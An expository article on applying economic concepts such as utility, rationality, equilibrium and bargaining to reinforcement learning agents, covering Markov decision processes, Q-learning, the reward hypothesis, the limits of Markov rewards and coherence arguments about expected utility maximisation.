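# Utility, rationality and bargaining concepts in the analysis of reinforcement learning agents

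## Reinforcement learning and the economic terms applied to it

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used this method to train programs that play backgammon, Go and video games, set prices and manage hotel bookings, and more recently to change how language models answer questions. Economists have long described goal-directed agents using preferences, utility functions, equilibria and bargains. Because both fields use the idea of an agent that maximises, researchers routinely apply economic terms to trained programs to explain and predict their behaviour. How well this works depends on what the terms are used to claim. "The agent maximises reward" can be a statement about the people who built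 the program, its behaviour or its inner workings, and each claim needs different evidence.

### States, actions, reward and return

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses an example small enough to check by hand, a simplified version of a bus-maintenance problem that the economist John Rust studied in 1987. Each period, a manager observes the state, which is whether a bus engine has low or high mileage, and chooses an action, which is to keep the engine or replace it. The reward is the number that a training procedure gives the learner after an action and uses to update it. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns a reward of 1, and the engine has a one-in-two chance of reaching high mileage by the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns 0.2, and the engine stays at high mileage. Replacing the engine gives a reward of −0.5 and always brings in a low-mileage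 engine.

A problem of this kind is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule, deterministic or random, by which an agent picks actions from what it has observed, such as "replace at high mileage, otherwise keep".

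What the training procedure tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. For a policy π the expected discounted return is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_{t+1}\right]$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time t, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. In the engine problem γ is 0.9, so a reward ten periods further off counts for about a third as much as one now.

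The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there onward. Richard Bellman's observation, published in 1957, was that the best achievable values must satisfy an equation that looks only one step ahead:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\left[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')\right]$$

The equation sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for the action that makes this sum largest. For the engine, the value is 5.34 at low mileage and 4.31 at high mileage. The best policy is to replace the engine at high mileage, because keeping it would be worth slightly less, 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31 = 4.08.

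One can find these values by starting with zero for every state and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the equation. In the first round, keeping the worn engine has a higher value than replacing it (0.2 against −0.5), because the calculation does not yet include rewards after the present period. In the second round, replacing it has a slightly higher value (0.40 against 0.38). Each further round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, which is why the equation has exactly one solution. The best policy depends on the discount factor as well as the rewards. With γ below about 0.61 and everything else unchanged, the best policy never replaces an engine.

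### Learning the values from experience

Bellman's equation contains the transition probabilities and the reward function, and often nobody can write these down. Reinforcement learning methods work from samples instead: the learner acts, sees one reward and one next state, and corrects its estimates a little. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run return of each action in each state, on the supposition that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. After each experience it applies the update

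$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the difference between the value estimated from the latest experience and the previous value in the table. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this difference that the update adds to the previous value.

Suppose that partway through training, the engine program's highest estimate at low mileage is 4.0, for keeping the engine. At high mileage, its estimates are 2.8 for keeping and 2.7 for replacing. It now tries replacing the engine at high mileage. The reward is −0.5 and the next state is low mileage, so the new estimate from this step is −0.5 + 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.1, which is 0.4 above the old one. With α at 0.5, the program raises its estimate for replacing from 2.7 to 2.9. Replacing now ranks above keeping, even though the step's immediate reward was negative. The method can learn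 about long-run reward from single steps because each update includes the estimated value of the next state.

A program that always took the action with the highest estimate would never have tried that replacement. Implementations therefore add exploration, for instance by choosing a random action a small fraction of the time. If the estimates are stored in a table, the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate falls neither too fast nor too slowly, the estimates converge to the true optimal values. Large problems need a neural network or some other approximation instead of a table, and convergence is then no longer guaranteed. In 1995, Leemon Baird constructed a six-state example in which Q-learning with a simple linear approximation makes the estimates grow without bound. The methods often work anyway. In 2015, a single network design trained by a version of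 Q-learning exceeded human-level play on 29 of 49 Atari games. But Rawat warns that these algorithms can settle on inferior policies with no outward sign that anything went wrong.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Q-learning derives a policy from estimated returns, whereas policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. Ronald Williams gave these methods their basic form in 1992. The policy is a function, typically a neural network, that has many adjustable parameters and outputs a probability for each action. Training runs the policy, records the actions and the returns that followed, and shifts the parameters so that actions followed by a high return become more probable. Other actions become less probable, since the probabilities sum to one. Returns depend partly on luck, which makes them a noisy signal. Most implementations therefore compare each return with an estimate of the expected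 return and use only the difference to adjust the policy. A popular variant, proximal policy optimisation, also removes the incentive to change the policy greatly in any one update.

Companies apply the same procedure to language models after first training them to predict text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. The reward usually arrives only at the end. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and its score serves as the reward. For mathematics or programming, the reward can instead come from an automatic check that the answer is correct or that the code passes its tests. Many procedures also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so training optimizes for more than human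 approval.

Training and use are separate phases in most systems. Engineers use rewards to update the parameters during training, then freeze the parameters and deploy the system. A deployed language model usually receives no reward as it produces answers. Exceptions include a hotel revenue-management system in Rawat's survey that kept updating its Q-values from realised returns during live operation.

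### How the two fields met

The term "reinforcement" comes from animal psychology. In 1898 Edward Thorndike reported on cats that he had shut in boxes with a latch. The first cat to escape the simplest box took 160 seconds, but by its 24th trial it pressed the latch within 6. The mathematics comes from the dynamic programming that Bellman and his successors developed in the 1950s and 1960s, which economists also drew on. *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance* (Charpentier, Élie and Remlinger, 2020) sets out the standard economic problem of how much a person should consume each period when income is uncertain. The state is the person's wealth and income, and the action is the amount consumed. The equation is Bellman's, with the utility of consumption in place of the reward, a substitution that is easy to overlook because it looks so natural on paper.

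Reinforcement learning also resembles a method used in macroeconomics. Standard macroeconomic models assume rational expectations, meaning that the people in the model know the true probabilities of future prices. From the 1980s on, some macroeconomists replaced this assumption with adaptive learning, in which people estimate those prices from past data. In the simplest case, they use the running average. If four past prices average 10 and the fifth is 15, the new forecast is 10 + (15 − 10)/5 = 11. Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, points out that this rule has the same form as the updates in reinforcement learning, where the new estimate is the old estimate plus a step towards a target. Under certain conditions the forecasts converge to rational expectations, though Moll adds that these conditions are fairly strong and that learning may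 be slow or never converge.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model* (2021) puts adaptive learning and reinforcement learning in a single model of an economy. Macroeconomists use adaptive learning to describe how people form beliefs, whereas reinforcement learning is often just a numerical method for solving Bellman's equation.

The economists' learning models of the 1990s come closest to reinforcement learning in name and approach. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) traces their development. In 1991, Brian Arthur gave each action a "strength" that changes after every round and determines how often the learner picks it. In 1998, Ido Erev and Alvin Roth used similar "propensities" that grow with reward. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho combined reinforcement with belief learning, in which players form expectations about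 what others will do.

Charpentier and colleagues equate Erev and Roth's stock of reinforcement with the Q-function in Q-learning, while Moll stresses that such models strengthen propensities directly and contain no value function. Moll's reading seems better, because payoffs accumulate in the basic Erev–Roth model. Ignoring starting values, an action that yielded 1 on each of ten tries has a total of 10, and an action that yielded 5 on its only try has a total of 5. The learner therefore favours the first action, whereas an estimate of average payoff would rank the second higher. So a learner can respond to reward, and be a reinforcement learner in the economists' sense, without at that moment favouring the action with the highest average payoff so far.

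### Preferences, utility, equilibrium and bargaining

Economic theory starts from a preference relation, which records, for each pair of options, which one the agent prefers or whether it is indifferent. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Such a function exists only if the preference relation meets certain conditions, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard list for choices under risk. An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices can be represented as maximising the probability-weighted average of some utility function. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) notes that the standard graduate textbook of game theory takes the preference relation as primitive and treats the payoff number as its representation. Reinforcement learning starts with the number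 instead, and that number may not represent any preference relation.

In this literature, rational choice means choosing an option that the agent ranks at least as high as every other available option. This requires consistency but puts hardly any limit on what the agent may want. Economists seldom observe the ranking itself, so they work with revealed preference, which is inferred from the agent's choices rather than from reports or internal workings.

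Rawat supplies a dictionary between the two vocabularies. Most of the entries match as mathematics and differ in where the quantity comes from.

| Reinforcement learning | Economics | Where the two part |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Utility per period | An engineer specifies the reward; an economist has to recover utility from choices |
| Discount factor | Time preference | Often a setting that keeps the computation stable; in economics, a trait of the person |
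| Policy | Decision rule | Economists also use "policy" for what governments and central banks set |
| Softmax policy | Logit choice model | The program draws at random; the economist's chooser only looks random to an outsider |

The softmax policy in the last row picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the "temperature" τ controls how random the choice is. The formula is the same as in the logit model that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s for human choices such as how to travel to work. With the engine values and a temperature of 1, the policy replaces the worn engine about 56 per cent of the time. An economist with a long log of those choices could fit a logit model, recover the gap of 0.23 between the values of the two options and attribute the scatter in the choices to unobserved tastes. The model would fit the data very well, but that explanation would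 be wrong because the scatter comes from a random-number generator.

When several agents interact, each one's payoff depends on what the others do. A best response is a strategy that earns an agent the most given the others' strategies, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Defection is the best response to either choice, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, although both agents would do better if both cooperated. Garrido-Merchán observes that game theorists treat an equilibrium as a prediction of what is consistent with rationality, without claiming that anyone will reach it, while reinforcement learning researchers treat it as the point an algorithm is supposed to reach.

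Bargaining theory concerns parties who can gain from an agreement but disagree about which one. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that point. For example, if two parties divide 10 units of money, care only about the amount, and would get 2 and 0 without a deal, the solution gives them 6 and 4.

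### Three claims in one vocabulary

Return now to the statement that the engine program maximises its return.

It may be the claim that the designer's objective, the quantity that training is set up to raise, has the form of a utility function. This is true of the engine by construction, because each possible history of the engine gets a number, its discounted sum of rewards, and the procedure favours policies with a higher expected number. The claim doesn't depend on any fact about a trained program. It is still an open question how many of the goals a designer might have can take this form.

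Saying that a trained agent has a utility function may mean only that it acts as if it had one. Such a description predicts what the agent does without implying that the agent computes it that way. Milton Friedman gave the classic defence of as-if descriptions in 1953, using the example of an expert billiards player. One can predict the player's shots well by supposing that he works out the physics, although he does not. But an as-if claim can be empty, because any policy maximises a reward function that gives 1 for doing what the policy already does. The claim is informative only when the utility function is simple, or when someone fixes it in advance and uses it to predict later choices.

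Or it may be a claim about mechanism, namely that the agent internally represents what counts as a good outcome and chooses its actions by how they contribute to that outcome.

Three programs for the engine problem show the difference between the as-if description and the claim about mechanism. The first is a planner that stores the rewards and transition probabilities and solves Bellman's equation before each decision. The second stores a finished table of Q-values and chooses the action with the larger value. The third contains a single line, "replace at high mileage". In the original problem, all three behave identically, and the same as-if description fits them perfectly. If the cost of replacement rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the best policy is never to replace. The planner changes its behaviour once the new cost is entered. The table-based program keeps replacing engines until further training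 corrects its values, and the one-line program never stops replacing them. Only the planner pursues the return in the sense of the claim about mechanism. The table-based program is an intermediate case, since it contains estimates of return but cannot compute new ones from what it stores.

Specifying an objective also does not guarantee that the trained program will maximise it or adopt it as a goal. The program can perform poorly on the objective because training stalled or the approximation failed. It can also behave as if it maximised something other than its reward, when the two quantities rose and fell together during training and the procedure could not distinguish them. In the same way, an agent might come to represent and pursue a goal that nobody specified.

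Writers on the subject often pass over these gaps. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Theories*, Marwala and Hurwitz (2017) ask whether using artificial intelligence to make decisions means that decisions will increasingly follow rational choice theory rather than show the loss aversion that psychologists find in people. They reason that machines work from the available information and, unlike people, do not change their minds for irrelevant reasons. They are inferring how a machine will choose from how one might design it. That inference is sound for a program that solves Bellman's equation exactly, but it is an empirical question for a language model that first learned to imitate human writing and then had its behavior adjusted by rewards.

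Theorems about what a reward function can express concern the designer's objective and do not determine how any particular program behaves. Choice experiments and market data provide evidence about behaviour. To identify the mechanism behind that behaviour, one has to look inside the program or, as with the change in replacement cost, alter the situation so that programs that previously acted alike would act differently.

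## When a reward signal amounts to a utility function

A reward function can represent an engineer's preferences only if those preferences have a certain structure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out the conditions in the 1940s for a single choice among gambles. Since 2019, several groups have extended their result to agents that act repeatedly and collect reward along the way.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

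The theory concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write A ≿ B if the agent likes lottery A at least as much as B, and A ~ B if it is indifferent. Write pA + (1−p)C for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, A ≿ B or B ≿ A (or both, in which case A ~ B).
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
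- Independence: A ≿ B exactly when pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C, for any C and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some p for which pA + (1−p)C ~ B.

Independence is the least obvious axiom. Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the bus and must buy her ticket before a coin toss decides whether she travels at all. Under independence she still buys the train ticket, because her choice of ticket matters only if she travels. Continuity means that any outcome ranked between two others is exactly as good as some gamble between those two. If she likes the train best and staying at home least, some gamble between them is exactly as good to her as the bus.

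A preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≿ B exactly when the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B. We can build this function from the break-even gambles. Suppose the train has a utility of 1 and staying at home has a utility of 0. If the traveller is indifferent between the bus and a 70 per cent chance of the train, the bus has a utility of 0.7. The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary, so the function is unique only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number. Showing that an agent has a reason to obey the axioms, such as avoiding exploitation, requires a separate argument.

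### From a utility function to a reward

In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, stated what he called the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to find exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

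They take a goal to be a preference relation over lotteries of histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. If the preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), and a reward follows at once. When a new transition t (one observation and one action) extends the history, let the reward be the change in utility:

$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$$

The rewards along a history then sum to its utility minus the utility of the empty history. In this sense, the hypothesis holds with no further conditions.

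The reward is difficult to compute because it depends on the history h. Suppose a robot's owner wants it to inspect as many different rooms as possible. Entering the kitchen should earn 1 the first time and 0 every time after that, so the latest observation and action are not enough to determine the reward. In general, computing it requires a complete memory of the past, which may be impossible for any bounded agent or observer to keep. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent transition. Preferences must meet a fifth condition to be represented by such a reward.

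Bowling and colleagues derive it from the way discounting works. If a transition t comes first, the difference in utility between two possible continuations A and B should shrink by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whatever A and B are:

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,[u(A)-u(B)]$$

Moving the negative terms to the other side and dividing by 1 + γ(t) turns this into a comparison of two lotteries, which needs no mention of utility:

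$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A$$

This axiom is called temporal γ-indifference. When γ(t) = 1, it means that an agent facing two equally likely histories does not care which one t delays.

The inspection robot's goal fails the test. Let t be a visit to the kitchen, A another visit to the kitchen and B a visit to the hall. On their own, A and B are each worth 1, so the difference between them is 0. After t, the history with A is worth 1 in total and the history with B is worth 2, so the difference is −1, which can't be obtained by multiplying 0 by any factor γ.

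Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) such that u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). The discount is therefore part of the goal. Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with arguing in 2019 that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference one might consider rational, so they let the discount vary from one transition to the next. The reward is also less flexible than a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, since one can rescale it but not add a constant. Adding 1 to the reward at every step would favour longer histories over shorter ones.

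A goal that fails the fifth axiom will often satisfy it if the designer changes what counts as an observation. If the robot's observation includes a list of the rooms it has visited, the latest transition determines the reward. The designer can also compute the reward from things only the designer observes and pass it to the agent. So whether a goal has a Markov reward depends partly on how the situation is described.

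### A ladder of stronger conditions

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had approached the same problem by adding progressively stronger conditions to the four axioms and deriving the form of utility that results from each. They assign utility to trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. Each condition in the table implies those above it.

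| Condition added to the four axioms | What it demands | Utility of a trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | A separate number for each whole trajectory |
| Memorylessness | The past does not affect how the agent ranks possible futures | Each step has a reward and a multiplier on everything after it: u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ) |
| Additivity | The past does not affect by how much one future beats another | The sum of the rewards |
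| Path-obliviousness | Only the starting state and the final state matter | φ(final state) − φ(starting state), for some function φ |

A driver on a two-leg journey prefers the coast road to the motorway on each leg considered by itself. Under the four axioms alone, he may want the coast road on the second leg only if he also took it on the first. Memorylessness rules that out, but still allows him to rank two legs of coast road below two legs of motorway. Suppose that on the first leg the coast road is worth 2 and multiplies the value of the second leg by 0.1, while the motorway is worth 1 and leaves the value of the second leg unchanged. If the second leg is worth 10 by the coast and 9 by the motorway, the whole trip is worth 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 by the coast and 1 + 9 = 10 by the motorway. Such preferences make sense if the coast road is pleasant but usually wrecks the car. Additivity excludes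 them. Under path-obliviousness, he is indifferent between the roads because both lead to the same town. That condition suits chess, where only the final position counts, but not figure skating, where the whole performance counts.

Bowling and colleagues show that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) may be any non-negative number, and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1.

Both conditions also appear in economics. The consumption problem adds up utility period by period, so it excludes a person whose enjoyment of today's dinner depends on yesterday's. To model habits, economists add past consumption to the state, which is the same fix as the robot's list of rooms.

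### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A designer may care about how an agent behaves, not only about the histories that result. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learner, Bob, through a reward function alone. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, each of which should earn more reward than any policy outside the set. It may also be a partial ordering of policies, which can leave some pairs unranked, or a partial ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that the halfway point within twenty". They prove that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

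A small case shows why. A delivery robot alternates between two corridors, 1 and 2, whatever it does, and in each it keeps either left or right. Its owner doesn't mind which side it uses, provided that it uses the same side in both. The acceptable policies are therefore left-left (LL) and right-right (RR), and the unacceptable ones are LR and RL. Let d₁ and d₂ be the discounted numbers of visits to the two corridors. If the robot starts in corridor 1 and γ is 0.9, these are about 5.26 and 4.74, and they are the same for every policy. The expected returns are

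$$J(LL)=d_1r(1,L)+d_2r(2,L),\qquad J(RR)=d_1r(1,R)+d_2r(2,R)$$
$$J(LR)=d_1r(1,L)+d_2r(2,R),\qquad J(RL)=d_1r(1,R)+d_2r(2,L)$$

The same four terms appear in each line, so

$$J(LL)+J(RR)=J(LR)+J(RL)$$

If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No choice of rewards or discount factor can achieve that. Economists would call the two choices complements, because the value of keeping left in one corridor depends on what the robot does in the other, and a sum of separate terms cannot represent complements. Abel and colleagues use the opposite version of this task, in which the agent must act differently in the two states.

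The owner could settle for just rewarding keeping left. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a reward can make any deterministic policy optimal by giving 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and −1 for each that does not. If a task is just one desired policy, the reward hypothesis is true and rather trivial. But this reward ranks the perfectly acceptable policy RR last of the four, below both mixtures. This matters because, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, training seldom finds the optimal policy in complex environments, so the reward has to rank the inferior policies correctly too.

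Another remedy is to record in the state which side the robot used last time, and give a reward of 1 for using that side again. A third is to use a *multidimensional* reward, which issues several numbers at each step. Multidimensional rewards are strictly more expressive than single-number rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a multidimensional reward that characterises it.

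To test how often such failures occur, Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly all settings some of the sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The result shows that inexpressible tasks are not limited to contrived examples, although random sets are a poor guide to the tasks people have in mind.

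One of their counterexamples is weaker because it requires a reward that distinguishes two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies lead to identical histories, so a preference between them is not a preference about outcomes. This objection does not apply to the corridor type of example, where the preferences violate temporal γ-indifference.

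A reward can also work in one environment and fail in another. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction that a robot should always be *able* to return to its starting point, whether or not it does so. In a known building, the engineer can list the places from which return is possible and penalise all the others, but that list is wrong in a different building. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in trivial cases, no ordinary reward captures such an instruction across all environments. This is a serious limitation because reinforcement learning is attractive partly for not requiring the engineer to know the environment in advance.

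### Risk, constraints and strict priorities

Economists usually model risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each additional unit adds less utility than the last. An ordinary reinforcement learner prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5, because the gamble's expected return is 5.5. If utility is the square root of the return, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of only 1.66, so the preference reverses.

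Skalse and Abate prove that an engineer cannot, in general, obtain this effect by choosing a different Markov reward. If two rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. This excludes the exponential, quadratic and power utilities that economists commonly use. The reason is again that a Markov reward cannot depend on history. Under square-root utility, a gain of 9 is worth 3 to an agent that has nothing but only 1 to an agent that already has 16. The engineer may be able to work around this in a particular environment, but the resulting reward might not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

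A concave utility of the total return satisfies the four original axioms but violates the fifth, and a Markov reward can express it if the agent's state includes its running total. Bowling and colleagues give an example with a penalty on variance, in which an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is heavy enough, the best choice is the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and recommend adding the earlier reward to the state. This change makes the right policy optimal, but the objective also violates independence, one of the original four axioms. Suppose the agent values a gamble at its mean minus its variance. It prefers a certain 10 to a certain 9. If each prize instead comes with a 50 per cent chance, and nothing otherwise, the values are 5 − 25 = −20 and 4.5 − 20.25 =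 −15.75, so the agent prefers the smaller prize. No utility function can represent both preferences, however much of its history the agent's state includes.

Constraints on averages have the same defect. Suppose a firm wants the highest expected profit for which the expected safety score is not negative. It prefers plan X, with a profit of 1 and a safety score of 0, to plan Y, with a profit of 10 and a safety score of −1. Plan Z has no profit and a safety score of 1. If the firm must choose between an equal chance of X or Z and an equal chance of Y or Z, both options satisfy the constraint. The firm then prefers the option with Y, because its expected profit is 5 rather than 0.5, which reverses the original preference.

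Strict priorities violate only the continuity axiom. They produce a lexicographic ordering, in which the second criterion matters only when the first is tied. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that an agent whose preferences satisfy the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, but its utility is a list of numbers compared in order. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) extend this result to sequential decisions in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. They assume that one outcome is so catastrophic that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. The utility then needs only two numbers, because the agent first minimises the probability of catastrophe and then uses ordinary expected utility to break ties.

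Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, under a condition like ordinary discounting, these lexicographic decision processes have a fixed, deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state, as in the standard theory. With constraints on averages, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. However, an agent that followed a lexicographic objective literally would give up any amount of output for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that cases without any trade-off may be uncommon, and that a single numerical reward may be enough when the environment is known. For example, if returns differ by at most 100 and the accident probabilities of any two deterministic policies are either equal or at least 0.001 apart, a penalty above 100,000 for an accident ranks those policies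 in the same order as the lexicographic objective.

For language models, the history problem largely disappears because the state already contains everything the model has written, so any utility function over complete answers could serve as the final score. The four original axioms still apply, however, and an objective that includes the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model violates one of them, independence. Suppose the original model gives each of two equally good answers half of the time. Always giving the same answer incurs the same penalty whichever answer it is, but tossing a coin between them incurs none. The objective is therefore indifferent between the two fixed answers but strictly favours the mixture, whereas independence requires indifference to the mixture as well. Training of this kind has a precise objective, but that objective is not the expected value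 of any utility function over answers.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including regularised objectives, the family that such penalties belong to. Several of the 17 can each express tasks that the others cannot. The most expressive ones are probably intractable to optimise in general, so an engineer who gives up Markov rewards usually makes training harder.

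### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went further than the reward hypothesis by proposing that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They wrote that this reward, a single number, could represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as risk-averse and risk-seeking utilities. They regarded methods with several objectives as solutions to special cases.

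Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, answered that a list of rewards is the more general form, since a single reward is a list of length one. They add that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when priorities change, while an agent that has only seen the total lacks the information to do this. They also argue that animals have separate drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, which work on different time scales and which no single signal could combine.

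An agent with many objectives can still have a single utility function, so part of this reply is weaker than it seems. Economists often use one function to describe a consumer who wants food, warmth and leisure, because the consumer will trade one for another at some rate. But Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several reward functions only as a weighted sum, so it cannot express "maximise whichever return is lowest". The same result generally rules out maximising a product of returns, as the Nash bargaining solution does with gains.

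Vamplew and colleagues point to compromises that no weighted sum selects. Suppose three policies yield (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. For any weights that sum to 1, one of the first two policies scores at least 5, while the compromise scores 4. But a coin toss between the first two yields (5, 5) on average, which beats the compromise on both objectives. The compromise is therefore worth having only if the balance must hold in every run. In that case the goal is a utility function over whole histories, and a single reward can express it once the agent keeps track of both totals. The argument counts against fixed weights and a reward without memory, but it does not establish that a goal of this kind needs more than one number.

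*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis as its third dogma, though it concedes that the hypothesis hardly deserves the name. It recommends keeping reward as one of several languages for goals. Its best objection is that preferences may be incomplete. Someone may hold that happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, have no common measure. Such a person isn't indifferent between the two, because if they were, a slight improvement to either one would tip the balance. A reward function must still assign numbers to both, so it settles comparisons that the designer never made. Extra memory, which helped with the inspection robot, does not help here.

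The expressivity theorems do little to weaken the claim of Silver et al. about intelligence, because a reward that fails to express some of its designer's goals might still be enough to produce a very capable agent.

### The objective and the trained policy

None of these results describes what happens during training. A reward both defines a task and guides the agent's learning, but Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside the second role.

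In the paper's one experiment on this, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a fire in a grid of twelve squares, where 35 per cent of its moves slipped sideways. One group of Q-learning programs received the conventional reward of +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. Another received a reward that the paper's algorithm had constructed from two very cautious acceptable policies. Over 50 runs, the programs given the constructed reward quickly learned one of those two policies. Those given the conventional reward approached them more slowly and never quite matched them. The comparison favours the constructed reward, which already encoded the answer, but it shows how much the choice of reward can affect learning speed.

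A learner may not even do best by maximising expected utility while it is learning. Bowling and colleagues cite 2015 work by Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter, who found that strict expected utility maximisation can do worse than optimism, which leads an agent to explore options it knows little about.

A change that is irrelevant to the theorems can still alter behaviour. In the engine problem, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the preferences and the best policy unchanged. But a softmax program with a temperature of 1 responds to the gap between the values of its options, and that gap grows from 0.23 to 2.3. The program then replaces a worn engine about 91 per cent of the time, up from 56 per cent.

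## Whether avoiding exploitation forces an agent to maximise expected utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to expect any particular agent to satisfy its axioms. In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro offered one: an agent that violates the axioms can lose things it values and get nothing in return, so a capable agent will avoid violating them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument, and it became a common reason for modelling future AI systems as expected utility maximisers. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs it along these lines:

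1. An agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is exploitable. Someone can offer it a series of trades, each acceptable to it, that leaves it worse off by its own lights.
2. Sufficiently capable agents are not exploitable.
3. Therefore sufficiently capable agents behave as if they maximised expected utility.

The conclusion is only that the agent behaves as if it maximises expected utility. Bales adds that the conclusion should also help predict what the agent will do, since otherwise it is of little use. He thinks that both premises are false as they stand and that the conclusion predicts nothing without further assumptions, but that weaker versions are defensible.

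### How a money pump works

A series of trades of this kind is called a money pump. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) uses the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and a dollar, and will pay 5 cents to swap a fruit for one it prefers. A trader charges it 5 cents each time to swap the apple for a quince, the quince for a pear and the pear for an apple. The agent now has an apple again, but only 85 cents. After twenty trades it has spent the whole dollar and has a pear, which it likes less than the apple it started with.

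An agent that knows the offers in advance can escape this version. Suppose there are exactly three offers and a refusal ends the trading. The agent foresees that if it trades the quince for a pear, it will then trade the pear for an apple, and it would rather keep the quince. So it buys the quince and stops, 5 cents poorer but with a fruit it prefers to the one it started with.

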